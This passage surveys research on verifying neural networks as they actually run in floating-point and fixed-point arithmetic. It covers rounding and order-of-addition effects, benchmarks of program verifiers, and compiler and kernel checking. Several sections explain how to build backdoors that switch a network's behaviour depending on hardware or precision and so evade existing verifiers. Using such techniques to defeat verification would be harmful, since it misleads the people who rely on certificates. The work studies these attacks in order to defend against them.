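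In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues instead exploited rounding inside the verifier. They chose weights that made the mixed-integer solver miscalculate the network's robustness. This let them hide a backdoor, meaning behaviour that an attacker builds into a network and can trigger later. Verifiers can prevent this particular error by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up.

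### The deployed network as a set of outputs

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) showed that it is not. Their argument starts from what a computer does with a sum.

A 32-bit floating-point number keeps 24 binary digits. Let ω = 2²⁴ = 16,777,216. The next larger number that fits the format is ω + 2, so ω + 1 lies halfway between two representable numbers, and the standard rule rounds it to ω. As a result,

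(ω + 1) − ω = 0, but (ω − ω) + 1 = 1.

The total depends on the order in which the three numbers are added. In 64-bit arithmetic, however, which keeps 53 binary digits, ω + 1 is exact, so both orders give 1.

Each neuron in a network adds up many products, and the program may add them in any order. Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme (2023), in *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks*, compared results from 75 platforms. On ordinary processors, the differences came mainly from instructions that handle several numbers at once. On graphics processors, they came mainly from the convolution algorithm, which the library chooses at run time. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) describes how this choice is made, through a process called auto-tuning. Just before the computation, the library times several versions of an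 operation and picks the fastest, which may differ from run to run.

For this reason Szász and colleagues define the deployed network's output as a set. Let E be an environment (the hardware, libraries and settings) and let R(x) be the set of all outputs that E can produce for the input x. Suppose a verifier reports that the output lies between L and U for every x in P. For a network with one output, the two kinds of soundness then become:

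- theoretical soundness: f(x) lies in [L, U] for every x in P;
- practical soundness: every member of R(x) lies in [L, U] for every x in P.

They proved that interval bounds with careful outward rounding always contain the exact result, but that bounds computed in one order of addition can miss an output that the program reaches in another. One of their examples uses 64-bit arithmetic to add 2⁵³, 1 and 1, whose exact total is 2⁵³ + 2.

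| Order of addition | Computed result | Interval bounds in that order |
|---|---|---|
| (2⁵³ + 1) + 1 | 2⁵³ | 2⁵³ to 2⁵³ + 4 |
| (1 + 1) + 2⁵³ | 2⁵³ + 2 | exactly 2⁵³ + 2 |

If the verifier adds the two small numbers first, its bound is a single value. A program that starts with the large number returns 2⁵³, which lies outside that bound. The bound is correct for real arithmetic, but it is too narrow for the program because the verifier's arithmetic was more accurate than the program's.

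A verifier that knows the order in which a program adds numbers can use the same order. When the order is unknown or changes between runs, the verifier has to cover every possible order. Ten numbers can be paired up and added in 34,459,425 ways, and a neuron connected to every pixel of an MNIST image adds 784 products. Szász and colleagues argue that finding the worst order is probably computationally hard. Each rounding error depends on the partial sum at that point, so the search means deciding which numbers to group together. Many grouping problems are NP-hard, such as splitting a list of numbers into two parts with equal totals.

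### Networks that detect where they run

A neuron that computes ω + 1 − ω from left to right can also detect the arithmetic precision, because it outputs 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic, whatever the input image. Later layers can use this output to switch the network's behavior.

The small example network shows how little an attacker has to add. Its output y = 1.5 − h1 − h2 lies between 0.5 and 1.5 on the unit square, so the property y > 0 holds comfortably. Now add a detector d = ReLU(ω + 1 − ω) and change the output to

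y′ = y − 2 + 2d.

Over the real numbers d = 1, so y′ = y, and the property still holds with the same margin of 0.5. On a 32-bit machine that adds from left to right, d = 0 and y′ = y − 2, which is negative for every input. A certificate doesn't help here, because y′ > 0 is true over the real numbers and the checker in Imandra ought to accept a proof of it. Testing the network in 64-bit arithmetic won't reveal the problem either.

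An order detector uses the same idea. The attacker arranges large terms and a small one so that the small one survives one order of addition but not another. Because the order can depend on the library, the chip and the batch size (the number of inputs the program processes together), the neuron can detect quite specific environments.

Szász and colleagues built detectors into a network for MNIST digits. They ran it with PyTorch and with Flux, a library for the Julia language, on CPUs and GPUs and with different batch sizes. The same weights classified 98.11% of the test images correctly in one environment and 0.11% in another. The second figure is far below the roughly 10% expected from random guessing because the designers intended the network to give wrong answers there.

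Szász and colleagues then ran a range of well-known verifiers on these networks. All of them missed the precision trigger and the hardest of the ordering triggers. Szász and colleagues concluded that no existing network verifier was sound for floating-point execution. However, Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, lists several tools that do account for the network's rounding, including those in the ERAN toolkit. These tools assume a particular number format and standard rounding rules, and Murray agrees that a mismatch between the assumed and actual arithmetic undermines any verifier.

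The attack is realistic when someone accepts a network from an untrusted supplier based on a verifier's report. It is weaker evidence of risk to a team that trains its own network, since training is very unlikely to produce a neuron with weights of 2²⁴ and −2²⁴ that cancel each other.

### Backdoors without a special neuron

A detector with enormous weights is easy to spot when inspecting a network. Möller, Pirch and colleagues (2025) did not need one in *Adversarial Inputs for Linear Algebra Backends*. They left the network unchanged and crafted inputs that it classifies differently depending on which mathematical library performs the multiplications. They did not test verifiers.

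In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) modified three standard image classifiers so that a chosen image is classified differently on two graphics processors. First they adjusted the weights until the two leading classes were nearly tied for that image. Then they reordered weights in ways that make no difference in exact arithmetic, or flipped five bits in the stored parameters, and repeated this until the two processors disagreed. They made 100 attempts for each pair of five Nvidia setups. In 32-bit arithmetic, the attack succeeded on average in about 94% or more of attempts for every pair whose results were not bit-identical. The altered models kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance.

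A robustness proof for the chosen image would almost certainly fail, since the decision boundary is now very close to it. But robustness verifiers check one image at a time, and the defender doesn't know which image to check. Further training is a better defence, since a single training step on clean data left at most 6% of the backdoors working. Training also changes the weights, so the developer has to repeat any proof about them.

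### How often ordinary networks change their answers

These attacks don't show how often a network fails when nobody has tampered with it. Möller and colleagues write that natural deviations rarely change a prediction. Several studies from 2026 have measured the failure rate, and it is very low for classifiers that run in genuine 32-bit arithmetic.

In *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, Rane (2026) converted four public image classifiers and one sentence-sentiment model with four common deployment toolkits. Rane then compared each converted model's decisions with the original PyTorch model's on 7,854 images or 1,938 sentences.

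| Conversion | Decisions that changed |
|---|---|
| Strict 32-bit, 34 conversions of all five models | none |
| TensorRT's default "32-bit" setting | up to 0.11% |
| 16-bit with TensorRT | up to 0.33% |
| 8-bit image models with almost unchanged accuracy | 2.42% to 4.07% |
| 8-bit versions of two small models for phones | 10% to 98% |

Zero changes in 7,854 images is still compatible with a true rate of up to 0.04%. Changing the batch size, the number of processor threads or the PyTorch version also made no difference, nor did moving the original model to a graphics processor in strict 32-bit arithmetic. Rane also cites Shin, who ran one model on seven classes of hardware and got identical 32-bit decisions on all of them. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) reports that reducing the batch size for text classifiers from 32 to 8 changed 0.000% of the labels in 799,620 comparisons.

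The second row of the table shows that a format's name can be misleading. TensorRT, Nvidia's toolkit, by default allows a format called TF32, which keeps fewer digits than true 32-bit numbers. A team that converts a model "in 32-bit" with the default settings may therefore deploy different arithmetic from what it verified. In the 8-bit rows, quantisation changes the function itself as well as the rounding. Measuring accuracy can miss these changes. One 8-bit version of the classifier ResNet-50 corrected 102 of the original's errors and introduced 114 new ones, so its accuracy barely changed even though 4.07% of its decisions did.

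Where 8-bit conversion preserved accuracy, it mostly changed decisions in which the original model's top two labels had nearly equal probabilities. In one case, the original PyTorch model gave "golden retriever" a probability of 0.14 and "cocker spaniel" 0.12, and the converted model's output was "cocker spaniel". Near-ties can also be resolved differently in 32-bit arithmetic. In an example from Schlögl and colleagues, two Intel processors label an image "shirt" with a confidence of 0.50000011, while an AMD processor labels it "coat" with 0.49999996.

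Systems that rank close candidates, or that build on their own earlier outputs, are much more sensitive to a change of platform. AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, produces several candidates and ranks them. According to *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (2026), moving it to another platform changed the top-ranked candidate in 18.0% to 22.3% of predictions. But the leading candidates' scores are often very close, and even changes made on a single platform altered the top candidate in 7.3% to 20.0% of cases. Language models choose one token at a time, and each choice affects the next. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) shows that even a short question can lead to diverging answers on different systems.

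The people affected can also differ between machines even when the overall rate hardly changes. *Same Model, Different People* (2026), a study of models that make decisions about individuals, compares which of a language model's decisions change when it runs with TF32 on each of two Nvidia processors. Of the decisions that changed on at least one processor, only 38% changed on both. A low average rate therefore gives little assurance about a property that must hold in each individual case.

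### Rounding errors in certified networks

A robustness proof for x covers a whole region of inputs, and it fails in practice only if rounding changes the class somewhere in that region. A changed answer on a typical input therefore does not necessarily break a proof. Murray measured proof failures more directly, using a certifier that computes with exact fractions and that Tobler and colleagues had formally verified.

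The certifier relies on a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast a function can change. Let m(x) be the margin by which the predicted class beats a competitor at x, and let K be a number such that moving the input by a distance d changes the margin by at most K·d. If

m(x) > K·δ

for every competing class, then no input within distance δ of x can get another class. The constant K usually overestimates the real change, so one might hope that this spare room absorbs the rounding errors.

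For three ordinary networks in 32-bit arithmetic, Murray found false certificates at distances between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, which are far too small to matter in practice. Murray also searched around every certified test image at the distances people actually use, between 0.141 and 0.3 for these networks, and found no false certificates. This is the most direct evidence available on untampered networks, but it comes from three fairly small models and a search that can miss counterexamples. It therefore supports a low rate of false certificates but can't establish that the rate is zero.

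Murray then tampered with the same networks by adding a constant of 10⁶ or more to each unit in the last hidden layer and subtracting its effect in the output layer. Over the real numbers, the two changes cancel almost perfectly. In 32-bit arithmetic, the large values cause large rounding errors that remain after the subtraction. The MNIST network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. For 24 of these, Murray found a permitted image that the program classified differently. The tampered Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks had 204 and 370 such failures, or 2.5% and 7.9% of their certified images. The certifier cannot distinguish the ordinary networks from the tampered ones because it does not check the size of the rounding errors.

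### Fixing the environment or covering all of them

Szász and colleagues propose, as a remedy, deterministic environments that the verifier models in every detail. The network would always run with the same number format and order of operations, and the verifier would reproduce both. R(x) would then contain a single output, so the verifier would not need to search for the worst order. Kernels with a fixed order of operations would supply part of such an environment, and fixed-point arithmetic would remove the dependence on order as long as no sum overflows. For existing systems, *TAO* (2025) mentions FPRev, a tool that works out the order in which a given combination of software and hardware adds numbers. However, the proof would hold only for one environment, and a new chip or a library update can invalidate it. *TAO* also notes that making computations reproducible slows them considerably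 and takes considerable engineering work.

Jia and Rinard considered several remedies in 2020. They warned that verifying a slightly larger region than necessary guarantees nothing, because an attacker can scale up the effect of rounding. They also asked the makers of sound verifiers to state which implementations their results apply to. This would take almost no effort and would at least let a user see when a proof and a deployment don't match.

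Murray's alternative is to allow for every order at once. When a program adds n products, the total rounding error is at most

((1 + u)ⁿ − 1) × (sum of the absolute values of the products),

plus a tiny term for numbers close to zero. For 32-bit arithmetic u is 2⁻²⁴. The bound holds whatever the order, so the hard search for the worst one is unnecessary. With 784 products, the first factor is about 0.00005. For the detector neuron, the products are ω, 1 and −ω, whose absolute values add up to about 2²⁵, and the bound allows an error of about 6. The actual error is 1. A verifier that used this bound would not be able to rule out d = 0, and so it would refuse to certify the network.

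Murray carries the bound through all the layers and changes the test to

m̂(x) − K·δ − (e₁ + e₂) > 0.

Here m̂(x) is the margin that the deployed network computes, e₁ bounds the rounding error in the margin at x, and e₂ bounds it at every other input within distance δ. Both e₁ and e₂ are needed because the constant K applies only to the real-number network. The proof goes from the computed margin at x to the exact margin there, then to the exact margin at the neighbouring input, and finally to the computed margin at that input. The new test rejected every false certificate that Murray's searches had found.

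It also rejects some inputs that are in fact safe. The table gives the share of test images that each version certifies.

| Network | Real numbers | 32-bit execution | 32-bit, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

The last column uses an additional 64-bit run of each network before deployment to measure the actual sizes of the activations and rounding errors, which permits tighter bounds. The loss is largest for CIFAR-10 because its inputs are large compared with the changes that the certificate has to cover. A network with the same architecture that recognises handwritten characters lost only 1.16 percentage points. The loss for a deeper or wider network is hard to predict from these figures. In one series of tests, it rose from 0.42 to 5.93 points as the layers became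 eight times wider, but using the measurements recovered most of that.

Murray checked the theory in the proof assistant Rocq, but the program that issues the certificates is unverified Python. The method certified nothing in 16-bit arithmetic. It also assumes that each operation rounds in the standard way, which excludes the fused operations, vendor-specific kernels and reduced-precision accelerators that large networks mostly use.

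## Trials of program verifiers on the code that runs a network

Murray proved a property of the theoretical network and then allowed for the rounding errors of the deployed one. Another approach is to verify the program directly, without the theoretical network. A proof that r(x) lies in Q for every x in P would replace the network contract and most of the deployment contract, leaving only the parts that cover the compiler and the hardware. Existing tools can prove such statements about ordinary C programs, using the numbers that a processor actually uses.

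A C program fixes the order of the arithmetic, which an ONNX file leaves open. Converters such as onnx2c and keras2c turn a trained network into plain C, mostly for microcontrollers; GPU code needs other methods. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of what can be found by checking the code. The activation function SoftSign(x) = x/(|x| + 1) never decreases over the real numbers, but in 32-bit arithmetic SoftSign(15) is 0.9375 and SoftSign(15.00000286) is 0.93749994. A proof that relied on SoftSign never decreasing would therefore hold for the real-valued function but not for the program that runs.

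### How a program verifier treats the code

The user first writes a short main program, called a harness. For the small example network, the harness lets x1 and x2 be any 32-bit floating-point numbers, assumes both lie between 0 and 1, computes y, and calls an error function if y is not positive. The verifier must show that no run calls the error function.

Bounded model checking turns all runs of a program up to a chosen length into one logical formula. It copies the body of each loop once per iteration, so a neuron that adds 784 products becomes 784 multiplications and additions. Loops in network code usually have a fixed length, so the copies can cover every run, but the formula grows with the network. Arrays become blocks of memory, and the tool can check that every index stays inside its block. Each floating-point number becomes 32 unknown bits, and each operation becomes a circuit that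 rounds as the processor does. An SMT solver then searches for input bits (64 in the example) that lead to the error function.

Abstract interpretation applies the idea behind bound propagation to program statements. The tool keeps a range, or a more detailed shape, for each variable and updates it at every statement so that it contains every value the variable can take. For a loop, it repeats the updates until the ranges stop growing, and deliberately widens them if they don't. It may keep a single range for all the elements of an array. It rounds all bounds outward to account for rounding errors. Abstract interpretation is usually much faster than searching over bits, but it can raise false alarms, as interval arithmetic did in the example. Many verifiers combine these two methods with others.

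Calls to the mathematical library are hard for either method to handle. The floating-point standard, IEEE 754, requires correctly rounded results for addition, multiplication and a few other operations, but only recommends that languages provide functions such as the exponential. The C99 standard leaves the accuracy of these functions to whoever implements them, so the same call can give different results on different systems. A verifier can reject the program, assume the function can return any number in a plausible range, or analyse the source code of one particular library.

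### NeuroCodeBench 2.0

Manino and colleagues tested eight program verifiers on 912 problems, from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. They knew the correct answers in advance, so they could count the verifiers' errors. For functions of one variable, they ran the code on every possible 32-bit input. They designed most of the other problems so that the answer followed from how the problem was built. The property being checked holds in 450 problems and fails in 462.

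The remaining problems came from VNN-COMP, and their labels are less certain. For the 125 problems in which the property should hold, Manino and colleagues had to trust verifiers that reason about real numbers. They could check the 208 in which it should fail by running the C code on the known counterexamples. They dropped two problems for which none of the counterexamples still worked.

Each verifier had 15 gigabytes of memory and 900 seconds of processor time per problem. It ran with the settings its developers had chosen for the 2024 SV-COMP, the annual competition for program verifiers. Manino and colleagues help develop ESBMC, one of the eight verifiers, but ran it unchanged.

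| Verifier | Correct | Incorrect | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 10 | 853 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 864 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 903 |

On average the tools answered 11% of the problems correctly and 3% incorrectly. Of the 225 incorrect answers, 215 were false alarms, which a user can often catch if the tool provides a counterexample. The other ten were false proofs, all from PeSCo.

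The results depend heavily on what the code contains. The table gives the average share of answers across the eight tools.

| Category | Problems | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single layers with 2 to 10 values | 86 | 42% | 4% |
| Activation functions | 57 | 25% | 16% |
| Mathematical functions | 58 | 16% | 14% |
| Networks with a limited rate of change | 108 | 9.8% | 0% |
| Networks that encode logical formulas | 96 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
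| Networks that approximate a polynomial | 96 | 6.6% | 0% |
| Networks that restore damaged patterns | 80 | 5.9% | 3.8% |
| Controllers from VNN-COMP | 296 | 3% | 0% |
| Probability networks from VNN-COMP | 35 | 0% | 0% |

The tools did worse on single functions such as the exponential, the logarithm and the sine than on whole layers, even though single functions look easier to verify. CBMC usually assumes that a library function can return any number, or any number in a reasonable range, so it reports counterexamples that no real library would produce. Other tools stopped without a result. CPAChecker, for example, stopped with an error at tanh and at memset, a standard C function that fills a block of memory with one value.

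To see whether better definitions would help, Manino and colleagues added the source code of MUSL, a mathematical library, to the programs. CBMC's incorrect answers fell from 121 to 25 and Pinaka's from 82 to 5, while their correct answers changed little. But ESBMC, which already uses parts of MUSL internally, solved 15 fewer problems and gave three incorrect answers. PeSCo's incorrect answers rose from 10 to 45, and 2LS, DIVINE and UAutomizer no longer answered anything. CORE-MATH, a library whose algorithms have formal proofs, helped CBMC and Pinaka less than MUSL did. Missing definitions explain many of the false alarms, but they don't explain why the tools solve so few problems.

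The more basic limit is size. Among the networks that encode logical formulas, ESBMC solved all those with five variables, four with eight, and none of the larger ones. The networks it solved have a few hundred parameters. In VNN-COMP 2026, four verifiers that reason about real numbers solved every problem in a similar benchmark with up to 100 variables. The formulas differ, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is very large. CBMC was the only program verifier to solve any of the VNN-COMP controllers. It solved 80 out of 296, even though these networks have at most 512 neurons.

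### What changed after the benchmark appeared

*NeuroCodeBench* (Manino, Sá Menezes and colleagues, 2023) described the first version of the benchmark, which had 32 networks and 607 properties. It joined SV-COMP for the 2024 edition. Developers could study it before the competition, and they eliminated most of their tools' incorrect answers. Manino and colleagues reran the yearly versions of one tool, ESBMC, on the 912 problems, and the results show how it was affected.

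| Version of ESBMC | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 211 | 115 |
| 2022 | 421 | 315 |
| 2023 | 436 | 295 |
| 2024 | 162 | 0 |
| 2025 | 231 | 10 |
| 2026 | 114 | 0 |

The peak in 2022 and 2023 came from a bug in ESBMC's k-induction, a method for proving that a property holds however often a loop repeats. In 2022 the tool declared 584 programs safe, and 234 of those answers were wrong. Many of the correct answers were probably luck, since a tool that declares every program safe would be right about half the time on these programs. Nobody noticed the bug until the first version of NeuroCodeBench appeared.

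The benchmark itself had bugs. In two problems about a lunar lander, a numerical bound was missing its exponent, so no input satisfied the precondition and any property would have held trivially. Version 2.0 joined SV-COMP for the 2026 edition and had a smaller effect than the first version. The drop in ESBMC's correct answers from 231 to 114 suggests that progress on this kind of code is uneven.

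### Networks that compute with integers

Much of the difficulty comes from floating point, and small devices often avoid it anyway. A fixed-point number is an integer divided by a fixed power of two. With b bits, f of them after the binary point, *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) defines the available numbers as

n/2^f, where n is an integer with −2^(b−1) ≤ n < 2^(b−1).

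With b = 8 and f = 4, these values run from −8 to 7.9375 in steps of 1/16. The program stores only n. Integer sums are exact and don't depend on the order of addition, as long as they fit in the available bits. A neuron multiplies and adds exactly, and loses precision only when it cuts the total back to f fractional bits. For 8-bit numbers and 784 inputs, 26 bits can hold any total. If the program always reserves that many bits, the set R(x) of possible outputs has only one member.

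In *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2020) verified quantised networks exactly by writing each operation as a constraint on bits and giving the result to the SMT solver Boolector. They added the products in a balanced tree instead of from left to right, which cut the median time per image at 6 bits from 3 hours 25 minutes to 18 minutes. At higher precisions, only the tree version finished. Their network for MNIST digits had 890 neurons. With a larger network of 2,238 neurons, they could verify it at 6 bits but not at 7.

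*Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) gives a theoretical reason to expect such difficulty. It shows that verifying quantised networks is PSPACE-hard when the conditions on inputs and outputs may also refer to individual bits. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains NP, and most researchers believe it is larger. Exact arithmetic therefore makes the question well defined but not easy, although the same report gives encodings several orders of magnitude faster than earlier tools.

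Program verifiers can also check fixed-point code. *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking* (2021) replaces each floating-point operation in a network's C code with a model of its fixed-point counterpart. The translation into the verifier's input is easy to get wrong. *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable* (2025) applies ESBMC to an 8-bit graph neural network. It had to transpose the weight matrices first, because PyTorch stores them the other way round and any proof would otherwise have been about a different network.

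### More bits do not always help

Giacobbe and colleagues showed that a network that is robust at 6 bits may not be robust at 7, and that robustness over the real numbers does not guarantee robustness at every reasonable precision. Rounding can produce this effect even in a single number. For example, 5/16 rounds to 1/2 with one fractional bit, 1/4 with two, and 3/8 with three (rounding the tie upwards). If a decision requires a score of at least 0.3, it is right with one bit, wrong with two, and right again with three. They built a small network whose robustness comes and goes in the same way.

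They then compared exact results for the quantised MNIST network with those of Reluplex, a complete verifier for the real-valued network. The comparison covered 244 images and changes of one or two brightness levels out of 255.

| Bits | Robust only over the reals | Robust only when quantised | Median time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 25.0% | 3.3% | 18 min |
| 7 | 6.6% | 1.6% | 1 h 29 min |
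| 8 | 2.9% | 0.4% | 3 h 41 min |
| 9 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 5 h 34 min |
| 10 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 8 h 58 min |

Much of the 25% seems to be an ordinary loss of accuracy, since the 6-bit network classified only 73.4% of these images correctly, compared with 94.7% for the original. At 9 and 10 bits, the two verdicts differ for one image in each direction. Some images were robust at 7 bits but vulnerable at 9 and 10. For this network, a proof over the real numbers is a good guide to robustness at 9 bits or more, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular image is robust at those bit widths.

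Other properties of a network can also change while its accuracy stays about the same. Giacobbe and colleagues trained a network to predict students' mathematics scores and computed the largest possible difference in predicted score between two students who differ only in gender. The difference was 15 points when the network was quantized to 10 bits and 22 points at 6 bits, while the average error stayed between 4.1 and 4.6 points.

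### The margin rule

A proof over the real numbers does carry over if it leaves enough room. Suppose a solver has shown that f(x) ≥ m for every x in P, with m positive, and that the deployed output never differs from f(x) by more than δ. Then

r(x) ≥ f(x) − δ ≥ m − δ,

and the deployed output stays positive whenever δ < m. For a classifier, both the winning score and its competitor can be off by δ, so the lead has to exceed 2δ. Murray's test for 32-bit certificates is a more detailed version of this rule.

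Someone has to prove, for the actual program, that the bound δ holds for every input in P. The bound cannot be assumed small for networks that detect where they run, like those in *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025).

For ordinary networks, δ can be built up layer by layer. Let e be the largest error in the values that enter a layer, let A be the largest sum of absolute weights into any one of its neurons, and let ρ be the new rounding error. The error after the layer is then at most

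A·e + ρ.

ReLU doesn't increase it, because max(a, 0) and max(b, 0) are never further apart than a and b.

In the small example network, m = 0.5. Suppose the program rounds h1, h2 and y to the nearest multiple of 1/16, and that everything else is exact. Each rounding costs at most half a step, or 1/32. The hidden values therefore have an error of at most 1/32. Both enter the output with weight −1, so A = 2, and

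δ = 2 × 1/32 + 1/32 = 3/32.

The deployed output is always at least 1/2 − 3/32 = 13/32, so the property still holds. This bound is slightly cautious, because once h1 and h2 are multiples of 1/16, 1.5 − h1 − h2 is too, and the last rounding changes nothing. Rounding the inputs to multiples of 1/16 as well would not break the property, because the rounded inputs still lie in the unit square, which the proof covers.

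Many devices cut off the extra digits instead of rounding. This can add an error of up to a full step each time, so δ doubles to 3/16, which is still small enough. Two fractional bits are enough for this network with rounding to the nearest number, since δ is then 3/8. Each further bit halves the bound, so the property also holds at every higher precision. The irregular behaviour that Giacobbe and colleagues found can occur only where the bound on δ is not below the margin.

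The rule also applies to rounding inside a verifier. The verifier in *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (2026) computes its bounds in fixed point. Small errors could change its verdict only when the certified margin is close to zero. In experiments, no verdict changed even when one source of error was a thousand times its usual size.

### Computing the error bound, or choosing it

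*Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (Debbas, Goubault and Putot, 2026) computes δ for a given network and its quantised version. It uses abstract interpretation with zonotopes, which represent each value as a centre plus multiples of noise terms between −1 and 1. In the example network, x1 = 0.5 + 0.5a and x2 = 0.5 + 0.5b, so z1 = 0.5a − 0.5b and z2 = 0.5a + 0.5b. Then z1 + z2 = a, which lies between −1 and 1, whereas plain intervals would allow anything from −2 to 2. Rounding to the nearest step adds another noise term with a coefficient of half a step. The method propagates the zonotopes through every layer of both networks and subtracts the results.

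The tests compared the method with a variant of *QEBVerif* (2022) on ACAS Xu, a set of small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. For the two smallest input regions, a version of the method with extra constraints gave error bounds that were about 70% to 85% narrower on average, in 65% to 80% less time. For larger regions, the *QEBVerif* variant gave tighter bounds. The basic version of the method was nearly 300 times faster than the *QEBVerif* variant and gave reasonable bounds. Speed matters because δ must be recomputed for every new region and every new choice of bits.

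A developer can also start from the margin and look for the cheapest code that respects it. *Fixed-Point Code Synthesis For Neural Networks* (2022) describes a tool that takes an error threshold from the user and writes C code with integer operations only. Lohar, Jeangoudoux and colleagues (2023), in *Sound Mixed Fixed-Point Quantization of Neural Networks*, give a stronger guarantee. Their tool Aster works in three steps:

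1. It bounds every intermediate value with interval arithmetic and reserves enough bits in front of the binary point to prevent overflow.
2. It uses mixed-integer programming to choose the number of fractional bits in each layer, so that the total error stays below the target at the lowest cost.
3. It gives the weights and partial sums enough extra digits that each layer's result is as accurate as the second step assumed.

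If the optimisation succeeds, the error stays within the target for every permitted input. Lohar and colleagues tried Aster on 18 controllers with 60 to 44,545 parameters. With its more precise input setting, Aster found a solution for 15 controllers at a target error of 0.001 and for 14 at 0.00001. For a car controller with 3,500 parameters, Aster took under 50 seconds, while Daisy took more than 2.7 hours. Daisy is a general tool that needs every loop written out in full. Aster's code for that controller ran in 27 machine cycles instead of 178.

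No setting produced a result for three of the controllers, because the bounds on their intermediate values grew to around a billion. For one of them, narrowing a single input range from [−133, −129] to [−130, −129] produced a result in 16 seconds. The failures therefore come at least partly from loose bounds.

These networks are much larger than those the program verifiers could handle, because Aster only has to bound an error and leaves the safety property to another tool. The controllers came without target errors, so Lohar and colleagues picked the two values themselves, and nobody has yet shown that these values are below the margins in the controllers' safety proofs. The guarantee also depends on a pen-and-paper proof and on the optimiser's arithmetic. Lohar and colleagues chose an optimiser with a tolerance of 10⁻¹⁵ because popular alternatives allow errors of up to 10⁻⁶, far larger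 than the rounding errors being bounded. A commercial compiler then turns the C code into a circuit, a step that Aster's theorem does not cover.

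## Proofs and equivalence checks for compilers and GPU kernels

Large networks usually run on graphics processors or special accelerators rather than as plain C code. A machine-learning compiler, such as Google's XLA or PyTorch's TorchInductor, translates the computation graph into kernels for that hardware. Establishing the deployment contract for such a network requires showing that the translation preserves what the graph computes and bounding how much it changes results through rounding. Most work so far addresses only the first requirement.

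### What the compiler changes

The compiler starts by rewriting the graph, replacing groups of operations with faster ones that should give the same result. In the small example network, it might replace 1.5 − h1 − h2 with 1.5 − (h1 + h2). The two are equal over the real numbers, but rounding happens at different points. A rewrite rule can also be plainly wrong, or correct only for inputs of certain shapes.

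The compiler then fuses neighbouring operations into one kernel, which avoids writing intermediate results to the GPU's main memory and reading them back. An unfused network might round the intermediate result h1 to 16 bits to store it, while the fused kernel keeps it in a 32-bit register.

Tiling cuts large matrices into blocks that fit into the GPU's small, fast memory. A neuron that adds 784 products may instead add them in seven groups of 112 and then combine the seven totals. This changes the order of addition, which may change the result. Tiling also makes mistakes more likely at the edges of a matrix that doesn't divide evenly into blocks.

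Finally, the compiler assigns the work to threads. An Nvidia GPU groups its threads into warps of 32 and blocks of up to 1,024, and the threads of a block exchange data through shared memory. A barrier is an instruction at which threads wait for each other. If one is missing, a thread may read a value before another thread has written it. Tests can miss such a data race, however many are run, because it causes errors only when the threads run in certain orders.

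### Three ways to gain assurance

A verified compiler comes with a proof that every program it produces behaves like its source. CompCert has such a proof for C, including floating-point arithmetic. Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026) say in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* that this approach requires proof effort and a separate toolchain. Researchers have also used Rocq to prove that optimising compilers for tensor programs are correct. But those compilers produce C or similar code, and Gaonkar, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verification of Compiler-to-Accelerator Mappings for Machine Learning Accelerators* that the proofs include no model of an accelerator.

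Translation validation checks each output of a compiler against its input, which requires less than proving the compiler itself correct. MLIR-TV does this for MLIR, a framework of intermediate languages on which many machine-learning compilers are built. It turns the program before and after a compiler step into logical formulas, and an SMT solver searches for an input on which the new program does something the old one did not allow. Exact floating-point formulas would take the solver too long, so MLIR-TV replaces floating-point arithmetic and long sums with a coarser model that allows more behaviours than the real operations have. This keeps its proofs sound, but MLIR-TV can reject a correct optimisation. Because it compares two pieces of intermediate code, its proofs do not rely on assumptions about the chip or provide any assurance about it.

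The remaining option is to write each kernel together with its proof, in a language whose checker rejects the kernel if the proof fails. Until recently this took far too much expert time for everyday kernels, but AI agents can now do most of the writing.

### Rewrite rules for tensors of any shape

XLA's algebraic simplifier contains hundreds of rewrite rules, and its developers have relied on unit tests to check them. One rule for padded convolutions covers only the easy case because, according to a comment in the code, the developers chose not to think through the general one.

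Arora, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *TensorRight*, prove such rules automatically. This is difficult because a rule should hold for tensors (arrays of numbers) with any number of axes, called the rank, and any length along each axis. Earlier automatic tools checked fixed shapes, which can make a wrong rule look correct. For example, suppose the left side of a rule keeps the first half of a tensor along each axis, and the right side keeps every second element. Both sides then set to zero every element whose indices, counting from 0, are all at least 1. For the list 1, 2, 3, 4, the left side keeps 1, 2 and the right side keeps 1, 3, but both become 1, 0, so the rule looks correct. With two axes, the first row and first column are not set to zero, and they differ between the two sides.

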